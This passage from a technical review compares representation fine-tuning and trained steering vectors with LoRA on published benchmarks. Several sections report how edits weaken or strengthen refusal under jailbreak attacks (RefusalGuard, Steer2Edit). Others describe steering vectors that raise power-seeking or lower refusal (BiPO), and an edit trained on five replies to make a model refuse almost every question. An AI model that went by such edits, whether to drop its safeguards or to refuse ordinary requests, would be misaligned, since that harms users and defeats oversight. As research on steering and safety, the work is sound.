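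LoFiT fits only if "layer" can mean any point in the network, such as the output of one head. CAA's function is also a rank-one LoReFT in which R is v scaled to length one, W equals R, and b is α times the length of v.

Papers differ in what they call ReFT. *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defines it as RED's scaling and offset, but Wu, Arora and colleagues prefer to call RED an adapter, a small trained module inside the network, because it acts at every position.

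LoReFT and DiReFT usually edit the representations of only the first p and last s tokens of the prompt. The edits still influence the answer because each new token attends to the prompt, whose keys and values the model computes once and stores. The extra work therefore does not grow with the length of the prompt or the answer. With LLaMA-7B, a rank-eight edit of the last prompt token at ten layers added about 0.05 seconds to the generation of 256 tokens. Unlike a LoRA update, the edit cannot be merged into the weights to remove this delay, because the weights act on every token rather than only the selected ones.

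The designer also chooses which layers to edit and whether the edited positions in a layer share one set of parameters. Sharing (tying) parameters between the start and end of the prompt halves the number of parameters.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and LoReFT edits every layer with rank eight and tied parameters. R and W each have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries, and b has 8. That makes 65,544 parameters per layer and 2,097,408 in total, roughly 0.03% of a seven-billion-parameter model. Smaller versions are common. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) notes that rank four is often enough, and ReFT-r1, a later variant, uses a single direction.

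Training uses ordinary examples of a prompt x with a desired answer y₁, …, yₘ. It minimises

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the edited model gives to each correct token when it has seen the prompt and all the correct tokens before it. The gradient flows back through the frozen model to R, W and b. For classification tasks, Wu, Arora and colleagues train a small classifier on top of the model at the same time.

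This loss needs no contrasting pairs and no guess about which direction matters. But it rewards any edit that makes the example answers more likely, including edits that match their length, format and tone.

### Several skills in separate subspaces

Since the rows of R are at right angles to each other, a developer can divide them into groups and train each group for a different purpose. Wu, Arora and colleagues tried this with a rank-eight edit on LLaMA-7B. They trained four rows to complete English sentences in German and the other four to follow instructions, using about 1,000 examples for each group.

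Wu, Arora and colleagues then asked the model how to reduce air pollution. With only the German rows active, it returned a short German sentence fragment. With only the instruction rows, it listed suggestions in English. With all eight rows, it listed them in German, though the training data contained no German instruction-following examples. They show only two such prompts and give no success rate.

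Zhou (2025), in *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models*, turns this idea into a method called CS-ReFT, which aims to stop training on one skill from damaging another. Each skill i has its own Rᵢ, Wᵢ and bᵢ, and a small network called a router decides which edits to use:

h → h + Σ αᵢ Rᵢᵀ(Wᵢh + bᵢ − Rᵢh)

The router outputs a number αᵢ between 0 and 1 for each edit. The experiment used four edits on Llama 2 7B and rounded each αᵢ to 0 or 1. Training fits the router and the edits together, so the examples don't need skill labels. GPT-4 chose the resulting model's answers over reference answers 93.9% of the time, compared with 85.6% for LoReFT.

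The higher score does not establish that separate subspaces prevented interference, and there is reason to doubt that they did, because Zhou requires orthonormal rows within each Rᵢ but gives no constraint that keeps different Rᵢ orthogonal to each other. When two subspaces overlap, their edits can add up and overshoot. For example, if two active edits are each meant to move the same coordinate from 2 to 3.5, each adds 1.5 and the coordinate ends up at 5. This overlap could not occur in the German experiment, where all eight rows belonged to a single orthonormal R.

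The router is also questionable. Its only input is the embedding of the first token, which is the same for every prompt if they all open with the same start token or template, as is usual with Llama 2. The router would then make the same choice every time. Its size also seems inconsistent with the reported parameter count. A network that maps 4,096 numbers to 2,048 and then to four has about 8.4 million weights, but the reported total is 0.0098% of the model's parameters, which is less than 0.7 million.

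Zhou measured only overall instruction-following and did not test whether learning one skill lowered performance on another. Zhou also did not compare CS-ReFT with a single LoReFT edit of the same total size. Zochi, an AI system, produced the paper's hypothesis, experiments and text, and human experts then checked them.

### Keeping an edit away from refusal

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the training examples are harmless. LoReFT has the same problem because its loss has no term that protects behaviours outside the training task. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) adds a penalty on edits that change the parts of the activation associated with refusal.

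Before training, RefusalGuard extracts a small set of orthonormal directions associated with refusal from the original model, at each layer it will edit. Let B be the matrix with these directions as its columns. BBᵀ then projects any vector onto the refusal subspace, keeping the part inside the subspace and removing the rest. If LoReFT changes h to h′, the added penalty is

λ‖BBᵀ(h′ − h)‖²

averaged over the edited positions and summed over the edited layers. A change at right angles to the refusal subspace costs nothing, so the edit can still learn the task in the remaining directions. The coefficient λ sets the price of moving inside the subspace, and λ = 0 gives ordinary LoReFT.

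Asif and Mohammadi Amiri varied λ on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Without the penalty, attacks got harmful answers 41% of the time after training, up from 7% in the original model. At λ = 0.1, the rate was 12%, while the score on useful tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. Raising λ to 0.5 brought attack success back to 7% and lowered the usefulness score to 0.749.

This is the most informative test of the penalty because the type of edit stays the same, whereas the comparisons with LoRA also change where the training acts. After fine-tuning on harmless medical questions, the LoRA model answered 79.2% of test questions correctly and had a 35% attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With RefusalGuard, the figures were 77.5% and 4%. In a harsher test, where the training data consisted of ten harmful examples, RefusalGuard cut attack success from 70.5% to under 1%, but accuracy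 on grade-school maths was 67%, against 76% with LoRA, which is a substantial loss for some uses.

The penalty leaves two gaps. It applies only to prompts in the training data, so if these are all medical questions, nothing directly limits what the edit does to a harmful request. It also covers only the change the edit itself makes at each layer, and later layers that process the edited activation can move it within their own refusal subspaces. Requiring the rows of R to be orthogonal to B would make the penalty zero on every prompt, but later layers could still move the activation in this way.

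### Choosing where to edit

LoReFT addresses three of the fixed vector's weaknesses: it trains the edit on the model's output, lets the shift depend on the activation, and can use several directions at once. It does nothing to preserve an activation's length, and its standard loss does not measure side effects. Choosing where to edit is also harder, because the designer has to select token positions as well as layers.

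To tune LoReFT for arithmetic on LLaMA-7B, Wu, Arora and colleagues searched over six choices of positions, four ranks, four sets of layers, and tied or untied parameters. That makes 192 combinations, before counting ordinary training settings such as learning rate and batch size. The best choices varied by method and task. On arithmetic, LoReFT did best when it edited all the layers, while DiReFT did best with rank 16 at eight layers. For following instructions, they chose rank four at four layers, with edits to the first and last five tokens of the prompt.

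They advise starting with every layer and a low rank, such as four, and then removing layers if the parameter count matters. Editing several positions always beat editing one, but too many positions or too high a rank could slow training. Yin and colleagues had difficulty tuning ReFT, which suggests that a hyperparameter search is still needed even with these rules of thumb.

The choice of positions seems to matter most when the model writes a long chain of reasoning. LoReFT beat LoRA on commonsense questions and instruction-following but trailed it on arithmetic, and Wu, Arora and colleagues suggest that edits to the prompt's activations lose influence as the answer gets longer. *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes the weakness to editing at fixed positions, which may have little effect on the output. Its method traces how information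 flows through the model and edits the activations that appear to matter most.

ReFT also needs examples of good answers, though sometimes very few. Wu, Arora and colleagues trained a rank-four edit at one layer of Llama 2 Chat on five replies from GOODY-2, a parody chatbot that refuses almost every question. Training took under 30 seconds. When asked whether people find poodles or doodles cuter, the edited model warned against swaying opinions and declined to choose. Wu, Arora and colleagues showed that five examples can change a model's style, but they did not measure how reliably the change appeared. In *Beyond Parameter Finetuning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train LoReFT edits without labelled examples. They work with graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network, and train the edits to reconstruct hidden parts of the input.

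## Representation edits compared with weight fine-tuning

LoReFT trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, and in 2024 Wu, Arora and colleagues also found it more accurate on most of the tasks they tried. In reruns on newer models, LoRA has mostly been more accurate.

### The 2024 results

Wu, Arora and colleagues ran four kinds of test:

- For commonsense reasoning, they trained on about 170,000 examples pooled from eight datasets. The model had to give its answer without any working.
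- For arithmetic, they trained on worked solutions written by a language model and scored only the final answers, on four sets of word problems.
- For instruction-following, they trained Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback, a collection of highly rated replies. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.
- For GLUE, they trained RoBERTa, a text classifier closely related to BERT.

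The table also includes DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the length and the direction of the weights separately.

| Test | Model | LoReFT | LoRA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 74.7 | 78.1 |
| Commonsense | LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Commonsense | Llama 3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 | 85.2 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 | – |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 51.1 | – |
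| Instruction-following | Llama 2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 | – |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | – |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 | – |

On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT trained a number of parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's total, compared with 0.83% for LoRA. About half of its 2.1-point lead over DoRA on commonsense tasks comes from one dataset, HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage. LoReFT scored 93.1 on it and DoRA scored 84.8. In instruction-following, LoReFT scored 81.9 with 1,000 training examples, a sixty-fourth of the full set, which is about the same as LoRA scored with the full set.

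LoReFT's clear failure was in arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that take several steps, it scored 26.0 on LLaMA-7B, while LoRA scored 37.5. Wu, Arora and colleagues blame the difficulty of the task and the fading influence of edits to the prompt, because each token the model writes adds another unedited activation for later tokens to attend to.

Two of their own results don't fit this well. LoReFT beat LoRA at instruction following, where replies can also be long. They also trained a constant rank-one edit to the last token of a short prompt, at a single layer of LLaMA-7B. For most choices of layer, this edit made the model recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without a mistake. The model had probably seen the book in pretraining, and it could recite random sequences of only up to 128 tokens. So an edit to the prompt can trigger a long text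 that the model can already produce, but it may be much worse at supplying new information for every step of a calculation.

### Borrowed baselines and parameter counts

Wu, Arora and colleagues copied most of the LoRA and DoRA scores from earlier papers, so the methods differed in hyperparameter tuning and training length as well as in what they trained. On commonsense reasoning, LoReFT trained for six epochs and DoRA for three. LoReFT still scored 79.5 on LLaMA-7B when rerun for three epochs with the same number of updates as DoRA, so extra training explains little of its lead over DoRA. On arithmetic, the shorter run lowered LoReFT's score from 42.6 to 39.3, leaving it further behind LoRA.

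On GLUE, whether LoReFT beats LoRA can depend on which baseline results are used. On RTE, a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, LoReFT with RoBERTa-base scored 79.0 against LoRA's 75.3 in one comparison and 79.9 against 86.6 in another. Both LoRA scores were borrowed from other work. The 86.6 came from a paper that may have picked its best training epoch using the same data it reported scores on, which would inflate the result.

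The comparison could be biased in either direction. Wu, Arora and colleagues tuned LoReFT on separate development data and point out that much of the earlier work tuned directly on test sets, which inflates the baselines' scores. But nobody retuned LoRA for this comparison, which could favor LoReFT. I would not give much weight to the 1.4-point lead over DoRA on Llama 3, although the larger gaps are harder to dismiss.

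The claim that LoReFT is 15 to 65 times more efficient than LoRA refers only to the number of trained parameters. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes roughly 16 bytes per trained parameter at full precision, which is about 0.9 GB for LoRA's 56 million parameters and 0.03 GB for LoReFT's 2.1 million. LoReFT therefore saves less than a gigabyte, while LLaMA-7B's weights occupy about 13 GB at 16 bits each. Both methods also have to run the whole model forwards, store many of its activations and send gradients back through its frozen layers.

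LoReFT and LoRA also differ much less in training time than in parameter count. In *HEFT*, Hill (2025) trained Llama 2 7B Chat for 20 epochs with each method. LoReFT used a rank-four edit at one layer, with 32,772 parameters. Rank-eight LoRA has about 20 million parameters if it covers every linear layer, roughly 600 times as many, but it took only three times as long to train (6 hours 52 minutes against 2 hours 19 minutes). Some of LoReFT's speed probably comes from editing layer 15, since gradients don't have to be computed below that layer.

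A small parameter count does help with storage. The instruction-following edit takes up less than a megabyte, so a developer could keep thousands of such edits for one model.

### Reruns on newer models

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained four newer models with LoRA, ReFT and full fine-tuning. They ran the baselines themselves, chose each learning rate on validation data and averaged results over five runs. LoRA and ReFT both used rank eight, and ReFT edited every layer. The six datasets covered commonsense reasoning, arithmetic and ListOps, which tests nested operations on long lists of numbers.

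The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points. The last column is for a much simpler edit, which adds one trained constant vector to the residual stream after each layer.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Constant vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.1 | −2.8 | −1.7 |

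ReFT scored lower than LoRA on all four models, and its losses extended beyond arithmetic. On WinoGrande, a commonsense dataset that tests whether a model can work out what a blank in a sentence refers to, ReFT scored 82.1 with Llama 3.1 8B, and LoRA scored 88.8. In the 2024 experiments with Llama 3 8B, LoReFT had scored higher than LoRA on the same dataset, 87.4 to 84.3.

The constant vectors beat ReFT in every comparison, even though LoReFT can represent a constant shift as a special case. LoReFT's poor scores therefore can't come from too little capacity. They may come from the training process or from differences in which tokens each method edits.

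Adila and colleagues also tested an edit of their own:

h → h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where φ is either nothing or a simple nonlinear function. With φ left out, this is essentially DiReFT without its constant term, at every layer. It averaged within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on each model with about as many parameters as ReFT. Adila and colleagues emphasise its location, after the layer has added its output to the residual stream. But ReFT edits the same place, so location can't explain the gap between them. The comparison is better evidence that ReFT is hard to train well than that activation edits in general are worse than LoRA.

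Representation edits and weight fine-tuning now perform roughly equally on instruction-following, and the four-point lead from 2024 has disappeared. Adila and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 examples and had a judge compare its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length. Full fine-tuning won 11.5% of comparisons, their own edit 11.0 to 11.3%, ReFT at every layer 11.0% and LoRA 10.5%. ReFT's original setting, rank four at four layers, won 9.5%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 points, so most of these differences could be noise.

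### Long reasoning

On mathematics, the newer results are worse for LoReFT. *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* compares the methods on five instruction-trained models, each trained on 5,000 examples. These are the GSM8K scores:

| Model | Before training | LoRA | LoReFT | BREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.3 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |
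| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 95.4 | 96.4 | 93.6 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.1 | 95.1 | 87.1 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 96.5 | 96.6 | 88.5 | 96.8 |

LoReFT made every model worse than it was before training. These models already solve most of the problems, so further training can improve them only slightly but can make them much worse. LoRA can also reduce accuracy. After training on harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B's MATH500 score fell from 59.8 to 43.7 with LoRA and to 42.6 with LoReFT.

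BREP, the paper's own method, is based on a different explanation of the arithmetic problem. The experiments behind it used RED-style edits, which act at every token, so their influence does not fade with length. In one experiment, the edited model wrote the opening of a solution and the original model finished it. Accuracy was slightly below the original model's for short openings and fell further as the openings got longer, so the edited model was evidently starting its solutions badly.

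In another experiment, a linear probe read a number's value from a direction in activation space, and pushing activations far enough along that direction caused mistakes in four-digit addition. More than 1,000 of the trained edits pushed activations beyond the level that caused over five extra errors per 1,000 sums. But only 21 of the edited model's errors (18.4%) involved confused or forgotten numbers, so damage to numbers is part of the problem but doesn't explain most of the errors.

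BREP modifies RED by training only on the opening tokens of each solution, editing only the first few tokens that the model generates, and adjusting the weight on the training loss to keep the average length of the offsets near a target. On Llama 3 8B, removing any one of these changes lowered the GSM8K score by 1.8 to 2.8 points. BREP beat LoRA on all five models, though by only 0.2 points on the two Qwen3 models.

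These experiments used RED-style edits, so they don't refute the original explanation for LoReFT. The effect of an edit to the prompt could fade over a long answer even if an edit to every token has too strong an effect.

Activation edits can also be trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for writing correct solutions. Adila and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this way on GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 10.2% to 84.7% with their edit, which acted at every layer, and to 81.5% with LoRA. The starting score is so low for a reasoning model that much of the gain may come from learning to finish in the expected format. Still, the edit beat LoRA on long reasoning.

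### Training weights and activations together

Hill's HEFT combines the two methods. It first trains LoRA and merges it into the model's weights, then freezes the merged weights and trains a LoReFT edit on top. Hill tested it on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Method | Epochs | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 20 | 83.36% | 2 h 19 min |
| LoRA | 20 | 85.05% | 6 h 52 min |
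| HEFT | 3 + 3 | 85.17% | 1 h 23 min |
| HEFT | 20 + 20 | 85.47% | 9 h 11 min |

Hill presents the short run as evidence of a strong synergy, but its lead over LoRA is only 0.12 points, or about four of the 3,270 questions, and the sampling error on each score is around 0.6 points. Hill also doesn't test LoRA alone for three epochs. At the speeds in the table, three epochs of LoRA would take about 62 minutes and three of LoReFT about 21, which accounts for the whole 83 minutes. The time saving comes from training for fewer epochs, and LoRA might have reached 85% in three epochs without LoReFT.

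Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and an activation edit together. The two tended to learn the same directions early in training, so the researchers forced the activation edit's output to be orthogonal to LoRA's, which usually helped. But compared with LoRA alone at double the rank (16), which has a similar number of parameters, the combination scored higher on five of nine tests, tied on one and scored lower on three. Its largest gain was 0.6 points, and its average was slightly lower, at 61.4 against 61.8. Neither experiment gives much reason to train both.

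### When an edit can become part of the weights

A short calculation shows why a developer can store LoFiT's offsets as biases. The attention part of a layer multiplies each head's output z by that head's slice of the output matrix, O, and adds up the results. If LoFiT adds an offset v to the head, then

O(z + v) = Oz + Ov

Neither O nor v depends on the input, so Ov is a constant bias, and offsets on several heads in the same layer sum to a single bias vector. JoLA's scaling can also be merged into the weights by multiplying the columns of O by the scaling factors.

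The same trick works for a LoReFT edit if it acts on the output of a single weight matrix at every token. Expanding the LoReFT formula gives h → Mh + c, where

M = I + Rᵀ(W − R) and c = Rᵀb

If h = W₀x, the edited output is MW₀x + c, so the developer can replace W₀ with MW₀ and store c as a bias. This changes the weights by Rᵀ(W − R)W₀, which has rank at most r, so the change is a LoRA update with B = Rᵀ and A = (W − R)W₀.

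LoReFT normally edits the residual stream, though, and no single matrix produces that. After a layer's MLP, h = x + Dm, where x is everything already in the stream, m is the MLP's internal activation and D is its output matrix. The edit turns this into

Mx + MDm + c

MD can replace D, and c can become a bias. But x reaches the next layer by addition, without passing through a weight matrix, so no matrix can absorb the M that multiplies it. Moving M into later layers doesn't work in general either, because they rescale the activation according to its length before using it. This would be true even if LoReFT edited every token instead of only selected ones. A constant shift of the residual stream avoids the problem because M is then the identity, so the shift can be merged exactly if it applies to every token.

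This also means that the two kinds of edit can do different things. Adila and colleagues illustrate the point with a layer that computes x + F(x), where F(x) equals x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Inputs of 2 and −2 give 4 and −2. Suppose the desired outputs are 4 and −1:

- Rescaling F, as weight fine-tuning can, never changes the second output because F(−2) is 0.
- Rescaling the whole sum, as an activation edit can, changes both outputs by the same factor.
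- Tripling F and then halving the sum gives 4 and −1.

The example covers one layer with fixed features, and in a real model, other layers could compensate for either limit. The example explains why combining the methods might help in principle, though the gains so far are negligible.

An edit that stays separate from the weights slows inference only slightly. At rank eight and width 4,096, a LoReFT edit needs about 65,000 multiplications per edited token, while one layer of Llama 2 7B applies around 200 million weights to each token. The edit is more likely to cause problems in practice by interrupting software that expects a fixed sequence of operations. Merging LoRA updates into the weights is also less useful on a server that offers many adaptations of one model at once, because the server has to keep those updates separate too, and they then add work at every token.

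Ostermann and colleagues classify ReFT as optimisation-based steering. They recommend weight fine-tuning for broad, lasting changes and steering for local or temporary ones. This advice is sensible for typical methods, but LoFiT's offsets don't fit clearly into either category, and ReFT needs gradient training, so it lacks one of the practical advantages they claim for steering. An edit's category is less informative than whether the edit depends on the input, which tokens it affects and whether it can be merged into the weights.

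### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start with an ordinary difference-in-means vector and use it to edit the weights without any training. They compute a vector for the attention part and the MLP part of each layer, then consider every attention head and MLP neuron separately. Let W be the matrix that a head or neuron uses to write to the residual stream, and let v be the steering vector scaled to length one. The edit adds a rank-one matrix:

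W → W + λvkᵀ, where k = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

The vector v sets the direction of the change in the output, and k determines which inputs cause it. For an input x, the component contributes v·Wx along the steering direction. The edit multiplies that contribution by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv‖ and leaves the output in directions orthogonal to v unchanged. If the factor is 1.5, a contribution of 2 becomes 3 and a contribution of 0 stays at 0.

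Activation addition pushes equally hard on every input, whereas Steer2Edit turns up or down what each component already does.

The method sets λ from the cosine between v and the component's average output. If the size of the cosine is below a threshold, the method leaves the component unchanged. Otherwise, λ grows with that size and takes the cosine's sign, so the method strengthens components that usually push towards the behaviour and weakens those that push against it. The threshold and overall strength still need some tuning, which Sun and colleagues do by a search on validation data.

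On Llama 2 7B Chat, Steer2Edit raised the refusal rate under two jailbreak attacks from 49.9% to 88.2%, but average accuracy on maths, coding and commonsense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%, a large drop. The model also refused about 66% of borderline but safe requests, up from 60%. At the same level of over-refusal, ordinary steering reached a refusal rate of only 60.5% under attack. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, Steer2Edit raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 40.3% to 53.1%, while the average on other tasks fell from 65.8% to 62.7%.

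Sun and colleagues also compared Steer2Edit with full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full fine-tuning changed the target behaviours but often damaged other abilities, and LoRA had almost no effect. But they trained both on small sets containing only examples of the desired behaviour, and they limited LoRA to rank one. The result favours Steer2Edit when there is little data, but it doesn't show how Steer2Edit would compare with a well-tuned LoRA trained on a few thousand examples.

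## Training objectives for a single steering direction

The constant vectors that beat ReFT in the reruns by Adila and colleagues have the same form as a difference in means and differ only in that their values are learned through training. Training adjusts the vector step by step to improve the model's output, and the training objective, or loss, defines what counts as an improvement. On one benchmark, changes to the loss and the training procedure raised the score of a single added vector from near zero to about the level of prompting, at least in a small model.

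### Raising the likelihood of example responses

The simplest objective needs only instructions x paired with responses y that show the desired behaviour. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, call the result a supervised steering vector. The model runs with h → h + w at one layer, and gradient descent adjusts w to minimise

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; h → h + w)

This is LoReFT's loss applied to a simpler edit. It fixes the first weakness of averaging, because the loss measures how likely w makes the target text.

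Supervised vectors did very badly at first on AxBench, which tests whether a method can work an unrelated concept, such as online gambling, into a model's answers. A language model scores the results from 0 to 2. On two Gemma 2 models, supervised vectors averaged 0.026, while differences in means averaged 0.239. Later in 2025, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues) used the same loss on the same models and layers, and its vectors averaged 0.650.

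The size of the edit during training probably explains much of the difference. Activations in these models have large norms, so a w with a small norm barely affects them. Adam changes each entry of w by roughly the learning rate at each update, and a run on 72 examples has only 36 to 216 updates. Wu, Yu and colleagues therefore train with h → h + αw, where the steering factor α is drawn at random from a fixed list that runs from 2 to 20 for Gemma 2 and from 20 to 200 for Gemma 3. With α = 10, the same change in w moves the activation ten times as far. The trained vectors had norms of about 20 to 30, and multiplying by α brings the edit up to the typical norm of an activation.

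Sampling the factor also made the scores much less sensitive to other training settings. But Wu, Yu and colleagues also searched 72 combinations of those settings for each method, so sampling may not account for all of the improvement. They still had to choose a strength after training, so for each concept they tried 14 values of α on five instructions and used the best one on five others.

### One direction for detecting and steering

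Wu, Arora and colleagues had already proposed another method, ReFT-r1, which uses one direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. The vector w has length one, and the detection score for token i is

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ·w)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. During training, the strength of the edit is the mean of the k highest detection scores in the text:

hᵢ → hᵢ + mean(top-k a) · w

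The loss adds a penalty on all the other scores:

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + λ Σ aᵢ (over tokens outside the top k)

Suppose k = 2 and four tokens score 5, 3, 0.5 and 0. The edit adds 4w to every token, and the penalty is 0.5λ. The first term of the loss favours a direction that makes the example response likely when added. The second favours a direction along which only a few tokens score highly, as expected of a detector.

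Averaged vectors detected concepts well on AxBench but steered poorly, a problem ReFT-r1 addresses. The benchmark supplies 144 labelled examples per concept, half of which express the concept. ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as difference in means and had more than twice its steering score, 0.543 against 0.239.

ReFT-r1's large lead over the first supervised vectors may again be due to scale. The score hᵢ·w grows with the length of the activation, so the edit has a reasonable size from early in training. When Wu, Yu and colleagues retrained supervised vectors with sampled factors, the vectors beat ReFT-r1's published scores at all four combinations of model and layer. ReFT-r1 doesn't prevent overshoot either, because its strength depends on the activations only during training. At test time it adds αw like any other steering vector, with α chosen by trial.

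### Comparing two responses

Likelihood training uses examples of what the model should write but none of what it should avoid. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a vector on pairs of opposite responses, using a method called bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO).

Cao and colleagues started from a problem with CAA, which reads activations at an answer letter. One CAA question asks whether to claim a buried hoard of gold without telling anyone. When they appended the letter for "yes", added CAA's wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue, the model advised against claiming the gold. The activation at the letter is evidently a poor predictor of what the model will write next, and averaging hundreds of such activations doesn't help.

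BiPO's data consist of a question q, a full response r₁ that shows the behaviour and a full response r₂ that shows the opposite. For either response, let

G(r) = log p(r | q; h → h + dv) − log p(r | q)

This is how much the edit raises the response's log-probability above its value in the unsteered model. The loss is

−log σ(dβ[G(r₁) − G(r₂)])

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is 0.1, and d is +1 or −1 at random. When d is +1, training adds v and rewards a shift towards r₁. When d is −1, it subtracts v and rewards a shift towards r₂. The same vector therefore learns to work in both directions.

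GPT-4 rated power-seeking in Llama 2 7B Chat's written answers on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 after adding BiPO's vector and 1.20 after subtracting it. BiPO could also make the model refuse harmful requests more or less often, while CAA's vector had no effect. With four persona vectors, MMLU accuracy stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%, compared with 45.9% for the unsteered model. The MMLU test used a steering strength of 1, but some of the more striking sample answers used 2.

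Cao and colleagues also added vectors for different behaviours together and describe the result as synergy. Adding the wealth-seeking vector to the power-seeking one raised the power-seeking score from 2.38 to 2.67. But the hallucination score also rose, from 2.64 to 3.24, when they added a vector for accepting less helpful, harmless and honest goals, even though those two behaviours have little to do with each other. The vectors may simply overlap, for instance in a tendency to answer "yes", so that adding a second one steers the model further in the direction they share.

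It is less clear how well BiPO works in large models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses it to make Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and reports that middle layers worked best. In *Steering Gemini Using BiPO Vectors* (2025), Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues at Google raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% on the first version of Gemini 1.5 while mostly preserving its capabilities. On the next version, prompting improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and they ended the project. Wu, Yu and colleagues cite this as evidence that BiPO is less effective in production-sized models, but it mainly shows that prompting improved.

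### RePS

Wu, Yu and colleagues' more basic objection to BiPO is that its loss compares the steered model with the original. The original model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, for example, and they argue that tying the loss to that model limits strong steering. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the comparison and treats the two steering directions differently.

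The training data are instructions with two responses each, an ordinary one, y, and one that includes the concept, y′. One instruction asks for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The ordinary response lists them, and the response for the gambling concept compares them to casino games. Let L(y) be the average log-probability per token of y in the edited model. RePS computes

- Δ⁺ = β⁺L(y′) − L(y), with the edit h → h + αw
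- Δ⁻ = β⁻L(y) − L(y′), with the edit h → h − ReLU(h·w)w/‖w‖²

and minimises −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻).

The first asymmetry is that the positive edit adds a vector scaled by a sampled factor α, while the negative edit removes any part of the activation that points along w. If w has length one, an activation h with h·w = 3 loses 3w, and one with h·w = −2 doesn't change. BiPO would subtract the same vector from both. Removal suits content concepts better, since a concept like online gambling has no natural opposite.

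The weights are also asymmetric. β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log p(y) − log p(y′) in the unsteered model, and β⁻ is the same with the two responses swapped. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens, with log-probabilities of −60 for y and −200 for y′. Then β⁺ is 140 and β⁻ is 1. Before the vector has any effect, Δ⁺ is 140 × (−2) + 0.6, or about −279. When Δ⁺ is this negative, −log σ(Δ⁺) is almost exactly −Δ⁺, so raising L(y′) reduces this term 140 times as much as lowering L(y) by the same amount.

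With weights like these, the positive half of RePS is close to plain likelihood training, and the removal half may account for much of what makes RePS different. Two findings by Wu, Yu and colleagues are consistent with this. RePS and likelihood training produced vectors that pointed in similar directions for the same concept, and preliminary tests led them to reject a version without negative steering.

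The table gives AxBench scores for a single added vector under each objective, with prompting for comparison.

| Model and layer | BiPO | Likelihood | RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.075 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.072 |
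| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.486 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 | 1.547 |

RePS beat likelihood training in every row, but by only 0.01 and 0.04 on the two larger models, where Wu, Yu and colleagues trained each vector once. Prompting scored highest in every row except the first. The jump between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 can't be attributed to size alone, because the Gemma 3 tests also used improved training data and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128.

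BiPO's low scores may be due to its scale rather than its loss. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained it with a fixed factor of 1, the setting at which the first supervised vectors scored near zero. They say they chose BiPO's factors to optimise its performance, but without a test of BiPO on the same sampled factors, the table can't separate the two effects.

The form of the edit also affected the scores, but the more flexible forms did not always do better. With RePS on the 27B model, a single vector scored 1.269, rank-four LoRA 0.982 and rank-four LoReFT 0.436. At layer 20 of the 2B model, the order was reversed, with LoReFT at 0.805, LoRA at 0.793 and the single vector at 0.606. Wu, Yu and colleagues think a longer search over settings might improve LoRA and LoReFT on the large models.

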